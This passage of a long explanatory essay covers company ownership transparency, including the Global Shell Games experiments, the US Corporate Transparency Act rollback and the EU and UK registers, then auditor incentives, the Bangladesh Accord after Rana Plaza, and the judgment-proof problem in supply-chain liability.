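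A control test does not catch a launderer who divides a company among several stand-ins. Five nominees with 20% each all fall below the threshold, and their promise to vote as he tells them is private. In Britain, where the test is a holding of more than 25%, four equal shareholders are enough. Lowering the threshold to 10% would force him to recruit 11 people, which is riskier for him, but it would make many more ordinary investors file reports. When nobody meets any of the tests, European rules have the company report its senior manager instead, who may also be someone the launderer hired.

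### Asking for a company without showing a passport

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find the real owner of any company. It also expects formation agents to check who their customers are. In the Global Shell Games experiment, political scientists posed as customers and wrote to formation agents to test whether they do.

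No complete list of formation agents exists, because in many countries anyone can sell companies. The researchers compiled their own by searching Google for terms such as "company formation" in every country. They found 3,773 providers: 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries. In 2010 and 2011 they approached providers by email 7,146 times.

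The emails came from 21 fictitious consultants, each with one of the most common male names in his supposed home country. These countries ranged from northern Europe and Australasia to West Africa and Central Asia. The researchers worked from the United States but used proxy servers to make the emails appear to come from Europe and East Asia. Every consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, which the researchers had learned from interviews and industry conferences are the reasons ordinary customers give. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed.

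The researchers wrote again if an agent did not answer within about a week, and asked specifically about documents if a reply was vague about them. They approached each provider twice, at least three months apart, so that it would not notice the pattern. They then sorted the outcomes by whether the agent demanded a government photo identity document and, if so, whether the copy had to be authenticated. The table also gives the results of a repeat of the study in 2020 and 2021.

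| What the provider did | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an identity document without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without asking for identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the providers that replied wanted no identification. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach about 11 providers, on average, to get an untraceable company. If each email had a 10% chance of producing such an offer, a customer who wrote to 22 unrelated providers would have a 90% chance of getting at least one, and writing the emails might take an afternoon.

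Providers in offshore centres were stricter than those in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 providers offshore before being offered an untraceable shell company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries. Allred and colleagues likewise analysed 2,161 requests to 1,639 providers in 176 countries. They found that providers in the OECD, which includes the countries that founded the FATF, complied with identification standards significantly less than those in developing countries or tax havens.

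American providers rarely replied, probably because so many serve only domestic customers. Of 2,996 approaches to them, 2,336 got no answer, 324 were refused, 62 led to an offer with a request for identification and 274 to an offer without one. An email to an American provider was therefore about as likely as one sent elsewhere to lead to an offer without a request for identification. But 82% of the 336 offers from American providers came without such a request, compared with about 20% elsewhere. Providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, which sell many companies to foreigners, were especially lax about identification.

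A provider that didn't reply may have been busy, or may have suspected that the customer was a criminal. Refusals were about as common for low-risk customers as for high-risk ones, so Findley and colleagues infer that few providers were quietly turning away suspicious people. The researchers also saw only what providers told customers by email. A provider that asked for nothing at first might have demanded a passport before filing the papers, and a bank might have demanded one later, although a related experiment found that banks were just as insensitive to the customer's risk.

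### What the messages and the new laws changed

Allred and colleagues also tested whether a reminder would make providers more careful. They randomly varied the emails, so that some mentioned the international rules on identification, some warned of legal penalties, some appealed to norms of proper behaviour, and placebo emails did none of these. The reminders had little effect across the whole sample. Providers in rich and developing countries were largely indifferent, while those in tax havens responded markedly to messages that invoked international law.

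The history of offshore regulation may explain this. Findley and colleagues compared the written laws of 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015. In 2000 the offshore centres had much weaker laws than the large economies, which then put heavy pressure on them. By 2015 most offshore centres had stricter laws on paper than most of the countries that had pressed them. An agent in Jersey who has watched the rules tighten for ten years has more reason than an agent in Nevada to take a mention of them seriously.

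Strict laws do not reliably produce careful agents, however. Differences in written law explained about 17% of the variation in how providers behaved in 2010. The FATF's grades on whether governments can find a company's real owner explained less than 4% of the variation among firms, and its grades on whether agents and similar businesses must check their customers explained almost none. These correlations are weak partly because the grades hardly varied between countries. On the rule for agents, 114 of 162 countries received the lowest mark and none received the highest.

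When researchers repeated the study in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of reform, they found no improvement. They approached providers about 5,400 times. The average number of providers a customer had to approach to get an untraceable company fell from 11 to 10, and among providers willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from 30% to about 40%. More providers refused outright, which partly offset this. Findley and colleagues warn that the difference may be too small to mean much. The second search for providers was more thorough, and some firms had closed between the studies, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers in 2016.

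The main change in policy over that decade was the spread of public ownership registers, but the experiment could not measure their effect well. It recorded whether an agent asked for a passport, while most of the new registers required owners to declare themselves without requiring proof. A country could therefore open a register without changing its agents' answers. The experiment is good evidence that customers could still buy untraceable companies in 2021, but weak evidence about whether a register helps an investigator after the sale.

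### The American register

The United States tried to build a register of companies' real owners that the police, but not the public, could search. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021, overriding President Trump's veto. From January 2024 the act required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The original rule covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

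Existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to file. On 3 December 2024 a federal court in Texas suspended the Act nationwide. Appeals and a second suspension followed, and the last nationwide order was lifted in February 2025, after a new administration had taken office. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American companies or citizens, and an interim rule later that month exempted them. Only about 20,000 companies still had to file, all of them foreign firms registered to do business in the United States. They made up less than a tenth of one per cent of the original number.

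FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the interim rule, gave cost as the main reason. FinCEN had estimated that filing would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour in the first year, or roughly $680 each, and that new reports alone would cost $3.3 billion a year after that. It argued that the vast majority of small businesses are legitimate and that their reports would not be "highly useful" to law enforcement, the Act's wording for exemptions.

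A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The Treasury conceded in the rule that the original requirement was "in retrospect, an unnecessarily broad approach", according to Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change would not compromise national security. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for the Act, replied that the rule "keeps the floodgates open" for criminals who launder money through American companies.

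The Treasury is probably right that nearly all the reports would have come from honest people, but the reports could still have been useful. A detective searches a register by company name and needs the entry for one company in a million. Exempting American companies because nearly all are honest also exempts the dishonest ones. The 2010–11 experiment also suggests that the exemption is misplaced, because the American agents who would sell to an unidentified foreigner were selling American companies.

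Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026. According to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), they argue that the Treasury has repealed a law by regulation, and that a foreign company can escape what remains of the requirement by creating an American subsidiary or transferring ownership to an American citizen. They also want to stop FinCEN from deleting the reports that American companies have already filed, which they expect it to do by 10 February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

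Opponents of the Act argued that the reports were an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected that argument as a reason to strike down the whole law, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, Pinner reported in *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* (2026). The Act has survived in court, but the Treasury has removed most of its content.

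Nobody can tell from this record whether an American register would have reduced crime. The Treasury stopped enforcing the Act before most existing companies faced a firm deadline, so the database was never close to complete. Banks still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts, but since February 2026 they have to check again only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information or if their own risk procedures require it. New York's own disclosure law for limited liability companies took effect with a narrower scope than its sponsors first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

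### Europe and the privacy objection

The European Union went further than the United States in 2018, when a directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement, in a case that an individual and a company called Sovim had brought against Luxembourg's business register.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious interference with privacy, but held that opening the data to everyone went beyond what was strictly necessary. A stranger could learn what someone had invested in and how much, copy the information and pass it on, and the owner could do little about any abuse. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had told the court that a "legitimate interest" in the data was hard to define in law. The court replied that this difficulty did not justify giving everyone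 access. It added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest.

Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries promptly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive gives the authorities direct access and lets people with a legitimate interest apply for access. Journalists, campaigners and academics who work on financial crime qualify without having to prove their interest in each company. The keepers of the registers normally have to answer applications within 12 working days, and they must verify what companies tell them. Member states had until July 2026 to write the access rules into national law and have until July 2027 for most of the rest.

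The privacy objection is strongest for someone like the owner of a small jewellery business, who has done nothing wrong and does not want thieves to know how wealthy she is. The usual reply is that she chose to use a company, and because the law protects her house from the company's creditors, she can reasonably be asked to disclose that she owns it. That argument justifies telling the authorities and those who deal with the company, but it is less convincing as a reason to tell everyone else.

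But limiting access makes errors harder to find. Anyone could browse the British register, so outsiders could discover that it listed one owner as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as a Mr XXXXXX, which Findley and colleagues cite as obviously false entries. A journalist who must apply for access can look up a company she already suspects, but she will find it harder to search millions of entries for a nominee or address that recurs, which is how an outsider would spot a network of shells. The 2024 directive's new verification duties would make this less of a problem if they work, but European countries have only begun to carry them out.

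### Checking identities in Britain

Britain, which is no longer in the EU, has kept its register open and is now trying to fix the entries. Since 18 November 2025, directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the registrar, usually with a passport or similar photo ID. Existing directors had a year to comply. Around 90% of live companies had complied by the first anniversary, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

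According to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026), 88.1% of companies had met the identity-check requirements on 11 November 2026, and Companies House was pursuing another 11.4%. It had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 85.55% of those due, leaving about two million overdue. Appointments are roles, not people, as Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) points out, and one person may hold dozens. Many of the overdue appointments probably belong to forgotten companies, but they will also include those of anyone using a false name.

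The checks have already improved the data. Companies House reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal details and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. It says better detection has prevented over 4,200 suspicious filings, including more than 2,700 attempts to form companies. It also estimates that a fully verified register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year in greater transparency. These figures measure the register's quality or predict its value, not whether launderers now move less money through British companies.

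The penalties so far are small. Courts have convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file an annual statement, treating missing identity checks as an aggravating factor, and have fined them a total of £32,745, or about £250 each. In September 2026 three directors became the first people convicted of the verification offences themselves, and were fined between £80 and £307 before costs. One of them had verified his own identity but let a colleague go on acting as a director without doing so (Mondaq, *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*, 2026). Fines of this size would probably not deter a launderer, but the risk of losing the company might, since it cannot file its annual statement until all its directors have verified their identities.

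A passport check can establish that a named person exists and is the one making the declaration, but not that he owns the company. A nominee with a genuine passport will pass, and the real owner need not be checked if nobody declares him. To catch a false declaration, Companies House would have to find out who instructs the nominee and whose money the company holds, and the best evidence of both is usually in a bank's files.

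The check still makes concealment harder. Before November 2025 a launderer could simply invent an owner. Now he has to find a real person willing to lend a name and a passport. Investigators can trace and question that person, who may name the launderer to avoid prosecution for a false declaration.

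## Who inspects, who pays the inspector, and the Bangladesh Accord

Companies House can legally require directors to prove their identity. In most chains no public body does the checking, so buyers or investors rely on a gatekeeper, a third party such as an auditor or rating agency. A good gatekeeper can cheaply recover information lost along the chain, since one competent inspection can inform fifty buyers. Inspections become less reliable when the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector.

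Suppose an auditor makes $500 profit on each yearly visit and expects a satisfied factory to rehire it for five years. If it fails the factory, the owner will hire somebody else, and the auditor loses $2,500. If it passes a factory with a locked fire exit, it loses nothing unless there is a fatal fire and someone traces the certificate, which would cost it, say, $500,000 in claims and lost customers. The false certificate is then profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 200, and most factories with locked exits never burn. Making the next fee independent of the verdict would change this calculation, and so would sending a second inspector, who could expose a false report without a fire.

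### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Many could not get out because the windows were barred and the exits locked. The New York Times article *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that the factory had received SA8000 certification only weeks earlier. SA8000 is a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety as well as wages and child labour.

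The certificate also involved a chain of intermediaries. Social Accountability International, a non-profit organisation in New York, owns the standard but leaves inspections to other firms. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate but had a Pakistani firm visit the factory. The factory seeking a certificate pays for it.

The factory paid for its own inspection, but that is only part of the explanation. KiK, the German discount chain that bought most of the factory's output, had commissioned its own audits there, and the exits were still locked on the day of the fire. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but a competent inspector would have checked how several hundred people could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

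Auditors had also visited factories in Rana Plaza before it collapsed. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had audited one, and the French company Bureau Veritas had audited another for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. TÜV Rheinland and Loblaw both said afterwards, correctly, that such audits did not cover the strength of the building. Changing who paid the auditors would not have fixed this. An honest auditor who works through a checklist of wages, hours and fire extinguishers will miss a cracked pillar, and the buyer will still have a report saying that the factory was inspected.

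### Ratings and rejected loans

Mortgage securities also had gatekeepers, the rating agencies. The big agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated. An arranger with a pool of subprime loans could then ask several agencies what grade they would give it and hire the most generous one.

The U.S. Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's earned $199 million from rating structured products in 2000 and $887 million in 2006, when this work brought in 44% of its revenue. Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

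A bad forecast can explain much of that record, since the agencies shared the general belief that house prices would not fall across the country. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found better evidence that payment matters in a quieter period, when Moody's started charging issuers of corporate bonds a few years before its rival Standard & Poor's did. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

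Arrangers also hired firms to examine loans before buying them. The largest, Clayton Holdings, compared a sample of each pool with the lender's own standards. According to the Commission, Clayton reviewed 911,039 loans between January 2006 and June 2007. It passed 54% outright and another 18% because strengths in the application made up for weaknesses. It rejected the remaining 28%, but its clients bought 39% of the rejected loans anyway. Those purchases came to about 100,000 loans, or 11% of all the loans Clayton reviewed.

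Even a client that sent back every loan Clayton rejected would have bought many bad ones. Suppose Clayton checks 500 loans from a pool of 5,000 and rejects 140, and the arranger sends all 140 back. If the 4,500 unchecked loans are no better, they include another 1,260 that Clayton would have rejected. Clients often chose riskier loans for the sample, so the true number would be lower. The Commission found that arrangers could use the rejections to bargain down the price of a pool, while investors never learned about them.

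Clayton's inspectors found the bad loans, but they worked for the arranger, which wanted the deal to go ahead and could pass the loss on. The investors who relied on the inspection had no right to see the results. Keith Johnson, a former president of Clayton, testified that he had offered the findings to the rating agencies. None accepted, and he believed that any agency that acted on them when the others did not would have lost business to its competitors.

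### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when the inspected party loses control of the inspector. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 of these plants with the regulator for two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a different audit system.

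In the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers repeated the readings at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures matched the engineers'. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

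Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% really did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully only for plants in the new one, so the cause was the terms of the job, not the character of the auditor.

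Pollution also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the most polluting plants. They had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could fine or close them once it had truthful reports. If honest auditors had reported to somebody without that power, the reports might have become more accurate without any fall in pollution.

The researchers changed how inspectors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment cannot show which change produced the results. Copying only the cheapest one might therefore not work. The US Congress considered having a public board choose the agency that would rate each mortgage security, but in 2010 it only ordered an SEC study, and issuers still choose the agency.

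### The clauses of the Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, clothing brands and trade unions signed a contract that applied similar ideas to factories. Forty brands, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions signed first, and 220 brands had joined by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) ran for five years, and campaigners treat it as different in kind from an audit because of its terms.

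Each brand had to name its suppliers and sort them into three tiers. The first tier had to account for at least 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output, and its factories received inspections, repairs and safety training. The second tier covered the brand's other large or long-term suppliers, which received inspections and repairs. Together, the first two tiers had to account for at least 65% of output. The remaining factories received a limited first inspection, and any that proved dangerous moved up to the second tier.

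A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for unions and brands and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. It appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. The committee could not interfere with his schedule or reports without clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. A brand could ask him to count its own inspections, but his team still had to visit every factory at least once.

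The inspector had two weeks to write up each visit and send the report to the managers, the factory's safety committee, the unions and the brands. He had to publish it within six weeks. If he found a severe and imminent danger, he had to tell the factory and the workers' representatives at once. The Accord's steering committee published a single list of all the factories in the programme, including subcontractors, but kept secret which brand used which factory.

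The brands then had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed dates. If a factory refused to take part, its customers had to warn it and then, if it did not comply, stop buying from it. Every signatory had the same duty, so a factory could not avoid the repairs by switching to another Accord brand. Workers kept their jobs and regular income for up to six months if the factory closed for repairs. They could also refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, a protection the workers of Rana Plaza did not have on the morning of the collapse.

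The Accord required brands to negotiate prices that made it "financially feasible" for their larger suppliers to keep their buildings safe and make repairs. Brands could also lend, invest or pay for the work directly. They promised to maintain their orders from these factories for two years if the business was commercially viable. These are the weakest clauses in the contract, because they set no figure that an outsider could compare with the price of a shirt. The duty to fund the inspections was firmer, with each brand paying in proportion to the volume it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

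Lastly, a union could bring a complaint against a brand. The committee had 21 days to decide the complaint, either side could appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. In Bovens's terms, the contract made the brand answerable to a forum that it did not choose and could not ignore. Audits paid for by factories or buyers had offered workers nothing comparable.

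The unions used this power against two brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that the tribunal in The Hague ended both cases that July, after the parties settled. In one settlement, according to IndustriALL, a brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains. The repair money comes to no more than about $13,000 a factory. The terms forbid the unions to name the brand. The arbitration clause produced money for repairs, but no public explanation and no ruling that could guide the next dispute.

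### Who pays the inspector now

In 2020 the Bangladeshi RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over the inspections. Its board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023) sets out the brands' current duties in Bangladesh.

| | 2013 Accord | 2023 agreement |
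|---|---|---|
| Who governs the inspections | Brands and unions, with a neutral chair | Brands, unions and factory owners, in equal numbers |
| Who pays for them | Brands | Brands and the factory owners' side, whose share was 30% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 50% in 2025 and 2026 |
| Most a brand pays in a year | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Middlemen | No specific clause | Brands must see that their middlemen support the programme, whether or not these have signed |
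| When a brand's duty to a factory ends | No specific clause, apart from dropping a factory that refuses to take part | After 18 months without an order, after the RSC expels the factory, or after a "zero tolerance" breach of the brand's own policy |

The inspected industry therefore pays half the cost of its own inspector. This is much less dangerous than the arrangement at Ali Enterprises, because no single factory can choose the RSC's engineers or withhold their fee after a bad report. Central payment had the same effect in Gujarat. But factory owners as a group have gained influence over the programme and have begun to resist parts of it.

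Workers can report hazards to the RSC confidentially, bypassing every hand-over between the workshop and the brand, and they have filed more than 4,000 safety complaints since the system began. In November 2025 the RSC planned to accept complaints about other matters, such as unpaid wages. The Financial Express (2025) reported that the BGMEA, the main association of factory owners, told its members not to answer RSC letters about these complaints. By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, pending a slower, phased plan approved by the board. The owners may simply have thought that a safety body should keep to safety, but a board without them could have gone ahead with the expansion.

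The clause on "zero tolerance" breaches could also work against the people most at risk. If a brand's policy treats unauthorized subcontracting as such a breach, the brand may leave a factory where it finds any, after showing the steering committee its evidence, and owe nothing more under the agreement, though the agreement asks it to leave responsibly and, where appropriate, to try to find the workers other jobs. The people who sewed the clothes in the unapproved workshop may never have been on the list.

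### Counting repairs and measuring effects

By 31 August 2026 the programme covered 1,759 Bangladeshi factories, 2.8 million workers and 246 brands, according to Textalks (2026), a trade news site. Inspectors had made more than 76,000 visits and recorded almost 294,000 safety findings, about 167 for each factory now covered. Average progress on repairs was 81%.

Factories could differ widely around that average. If 1,300 of them had finished 95% of their repairs, the other 459 would have finished only about 41%. Something like this may well be true, since the Accord acknowledges that hundreds of factories still have hazards to repair. The percentage also counts every finding equally, although a single locked gate matters more than a dozen missing signs.

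Fatal accidents still happen in the industry, with or without inspections. On 20 September 2026 a gas explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, near Dhaka, killed at least nine people, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). RSC engineers' early observations pointed to a spark from an electric supply line near the site boundary.

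The counts are good evidence that inspectors found hazards and factories removed many of them, but weaker evidence that the Accord caused all the improvement, because nobody assigned factories to it at random. Factories that sold to European brands were probably larger and better run from the start, and after 2013 the government, the American buyers and the press were also pressing for safer factories.

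The best causal evidence comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme that North American companies set up in 2013 without unions as parties. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with the Alliance and 84 of its supplier factories. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many had them only on paper. The Alliance enforced the law in a randomly chosen group of the 84. Those factories complied better, their committees improved on measures of how well they worked, and physical safety improved slightly. Boudreau found no sign that wages, employment or productivity suffered. The gains were larger in factories that were already well managed.

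Her experiment shows that buyers can make suppliers obey a labour law without evident harm to the workers. It did not test fire doors, structural repairs, published reports or arbitration, which are the expensive and distinctive parts of the Accord.

Studies of the whole industry found more mixed results. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi industries before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved markedly, and wages rose by roughly a tenth. *Anti-sweatshop Activism and the Safety-Employment Tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) compared Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that tracked it before 2013. The paper estimated that Bangladesh ended up with about a third fewer garment factories and more than a quarter fewer garment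 jobs than it would have had without the reforms.

Neither study isolates the Accord's effect. The government raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 77% at the end of 2013, which could account for the higher pay and some of the lost jobs. A synthetic control is also reliable only to the extent that the comparison countries resemble Bangladesh, and few do, because garments bring in four-fifths of its export earnings. The estimate of lost jobs is therefore uncertain, but it is too large for the Accord's supporters to dismiss by citing Boudreau, who studied a much cheaper measure in factories that stayed open.

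Theory gives some support to the Accord's collective design. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fashion Brands Can Best Ensure Worker Safety in Developing Nations* describes a model by Caro, Chintapalli, Rajaram and Tang that compares brands that audit suppliers alone with brands that audit and penalise them together. Joint audits cost each brand less and can be more thorough, and a factory has more to lose when all its customers act at once. In the model, compliance and the brands' profits rise, while the suppliers' profits fall. The brands can make up that loss by sharing the cost of repairs, and in some conditions both sides then gain.

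### Workshops, costs and departures

The Accord's clearest limit is that it covers only factories that signatory brands declare. By comparison, the BGMEA alone represents around 4,000 factories, according to Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026). An unapproved workshop is on the list only if somebody admits to using it. In its Rana Plaza anniversary statement of April 2026, the International Accord recalled a fire in Mirpur, Dhaka, that killed at least 16 people because the exits were locked. To the Accord's knowledge, no signatory brand had listed the premises.

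The International Accord's *Factory Disclosure* now publishes a list of covered factories every month. If a union organiser finds a signatory brand's label in a workshop that is not on the list, she has evidence that an order was passed to a workshop outside the Accord. She still needs someone inside to show her the label, and she cannot tell from the lists alone which approved factory passed the order on, because they do not connect factories to brands.

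Suppliers object mainly to the cost. The BGMEA argues that many smaller firms occupy rented or ageing buildings and cannot finish every repair at once, according to BSS's *BGMEA, DIFE hold dialogue on factory licensing reforms, SME compliance challenges*. The BGMEA wants the government to renew these firms' licences on condition that repairs continue. Factory owners have an interest in easier licences, but tenants who would have to pay for a sprinkler system in somebody else's building face a real difficulty. The garment minimum wage will also rise by 36% in January 2027. If brands do not raise their prices, fire doors and higher wages will have to be paid for out of the same margin, which the clause on feasible prices was supposed to prevent.

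Factories that refuse to make repairs can also lose their customers. By the autumn of 2018 the Accord had cut off 109 factories and the Alliance had suspended 177, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The threat needs to be credible, and a factory that ignores a dangerous building ought to lose its business. But its workers lose those orders too, and some may end up in workshops that nobody inspects. The first Accord obliged brands to make reasonable efforts to find them jobs with safe suppliers, which is much harder to enforce than the requirement to stop buying.

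A voluntary contract also depends on brands joining and staying in it, and some never joined. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, which lobbies for garment workers, Gap helped draft an earlier agreement, then announced in October 2012 that it would rely on monitoring that it controlled.

Pakistan got its own Accord in January 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises. When it came up for renewal in 2026, four brands declined to renew, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). Hugo Boss said it would continue its internal audits and other checks. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported campaigners' reply that inspectors had already found lockable gates and blocked exit routes at one of Hugo Boss's suppliers, and that the public repair plans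 still listed these hazards as unresolved.

After protests outside its London shop and months of criticism from unions, Hugo Boss changed its mind and said in October 2026 that it would rejoin the Pakistan Accord on 1 January 2027, according to Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The campaigners had evidence from the published inspection reports and a well-known label to target.

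### The agreement that expires in December

The Bangladesh agreement ends on 31 December 2026 and has no automatic renewal clause. The International Accord, the wider framework it belongs to, renews automatically for another three years. The International Accord (2026) announced in September that 300 brands had signed the framework, the most for any of the agreements. That support should make a new Bangladesh agreement likely, but in April 2026 the brands and unions were only preparing to negotiate one, and Textalks still described the talks as in preparation when it published the end-of-August figures.

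The two sides missed an earlier deadline in 2021 and extended the previous commitments by three months to continue talks, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months*. Unions and campaigners warned then that the RSC would not impose the same legal obligations on individual brands, and the same concern applies now. If the agreement lapses, the RSC can keep inspecting factories and publishing its findings, but brands will no longer have a contractual duty under the agreement to make Bangladeshi suppliers do the repairs, or to stop buying from those that refuse.

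## Making the firm at the top of the chain liable

The Accord binds only the brands that sign it. A law making every brand liable for harm further down its supply chain would also cover those that haven't signed. The economic argument for such a law starts with the point that a poor contractor has little to lose.

### Why a contractor with few assets takes less care

Suppose a workshop has a 10% chance each year of a fire that would cause $100,000 of harm. A second staircase would cost $5,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. It is worth having, because it would reduce the expected harm from $10,000 a year to $2,000. But the contractor who runs the workshop owns only $20,000, and a court cannot take more than that. The staircase would cut his expected payment from $2,000 a year to $400, which saves him less than it costs, so he does not install it. A lead firm that had to pay for the full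 harm would save $8,000 a year, so it would pay for the staircase.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the general theory. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, so he takes too many risks and too little care. The contractor has a stronger reason to take care under a negligence rule, where he owes nothing if he took proper care, than under strict liability, where he is liable for any fire.

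| Contractor's assets | What the staircase saves him under strict liability | What it saves him under a negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 100 | 8 | 10 |

The contractor pays for the staircase if it saves him more than its cost of 5. That requires assets of more than 62.5 under strict liability and more than 50 under a negligence rule, so a contractor who owns 20 won't pay for it under either rule.

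He is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover would cost him 10 a year without the staircase, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses he would never have to bear. If the law forces him to buy cover and the insurer can check for the staircase, building it will cut his premium from 10 to 2, so he will build it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and he has even less reason to build it, because he no longer risks his own 20. The law could instead require him to own 100 before he opens a workshop, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that such requirements can shut out people with few assets who ought to be in business.

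The remaining option is to make someone else liable too. According to Shavell, this works only if the other party has assets at stake and can control what the contractor does. In the example, the lead firm gains 3 after paying for the staircase. If it would cost more than 3 to make sure the contractor built the staircase and kept it clear, the firm will accept the risk instead. The rule would then compensate the victims of a fire without preventing it.

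The victims must also be able to find the lead firm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used the same terms for defendants who cannot pay and defendants who escape detection, and propose distinguishing the two. If victims can trace the order to the lead firm only half the time, the staircase saves the firm 4 on average, which is less than it costs. A rich firm that is hard to trace will therefore take as little care as a poor one.

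### The jobbers' agreements

In the early twentieth century, many New York clothing firms, known as jobbers, designed and sold clothes but hired small contractors to sew them, which let the jobbers avoid both factories and unions. The International Ladies Garment Workers' Union argued that the jobber and the contractor were joint employers, because a contractor could pay workers only what the jobber's price allowed. *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* (Anner, Bair and Blasi, 2012) describes how the union made jobbers accept this.

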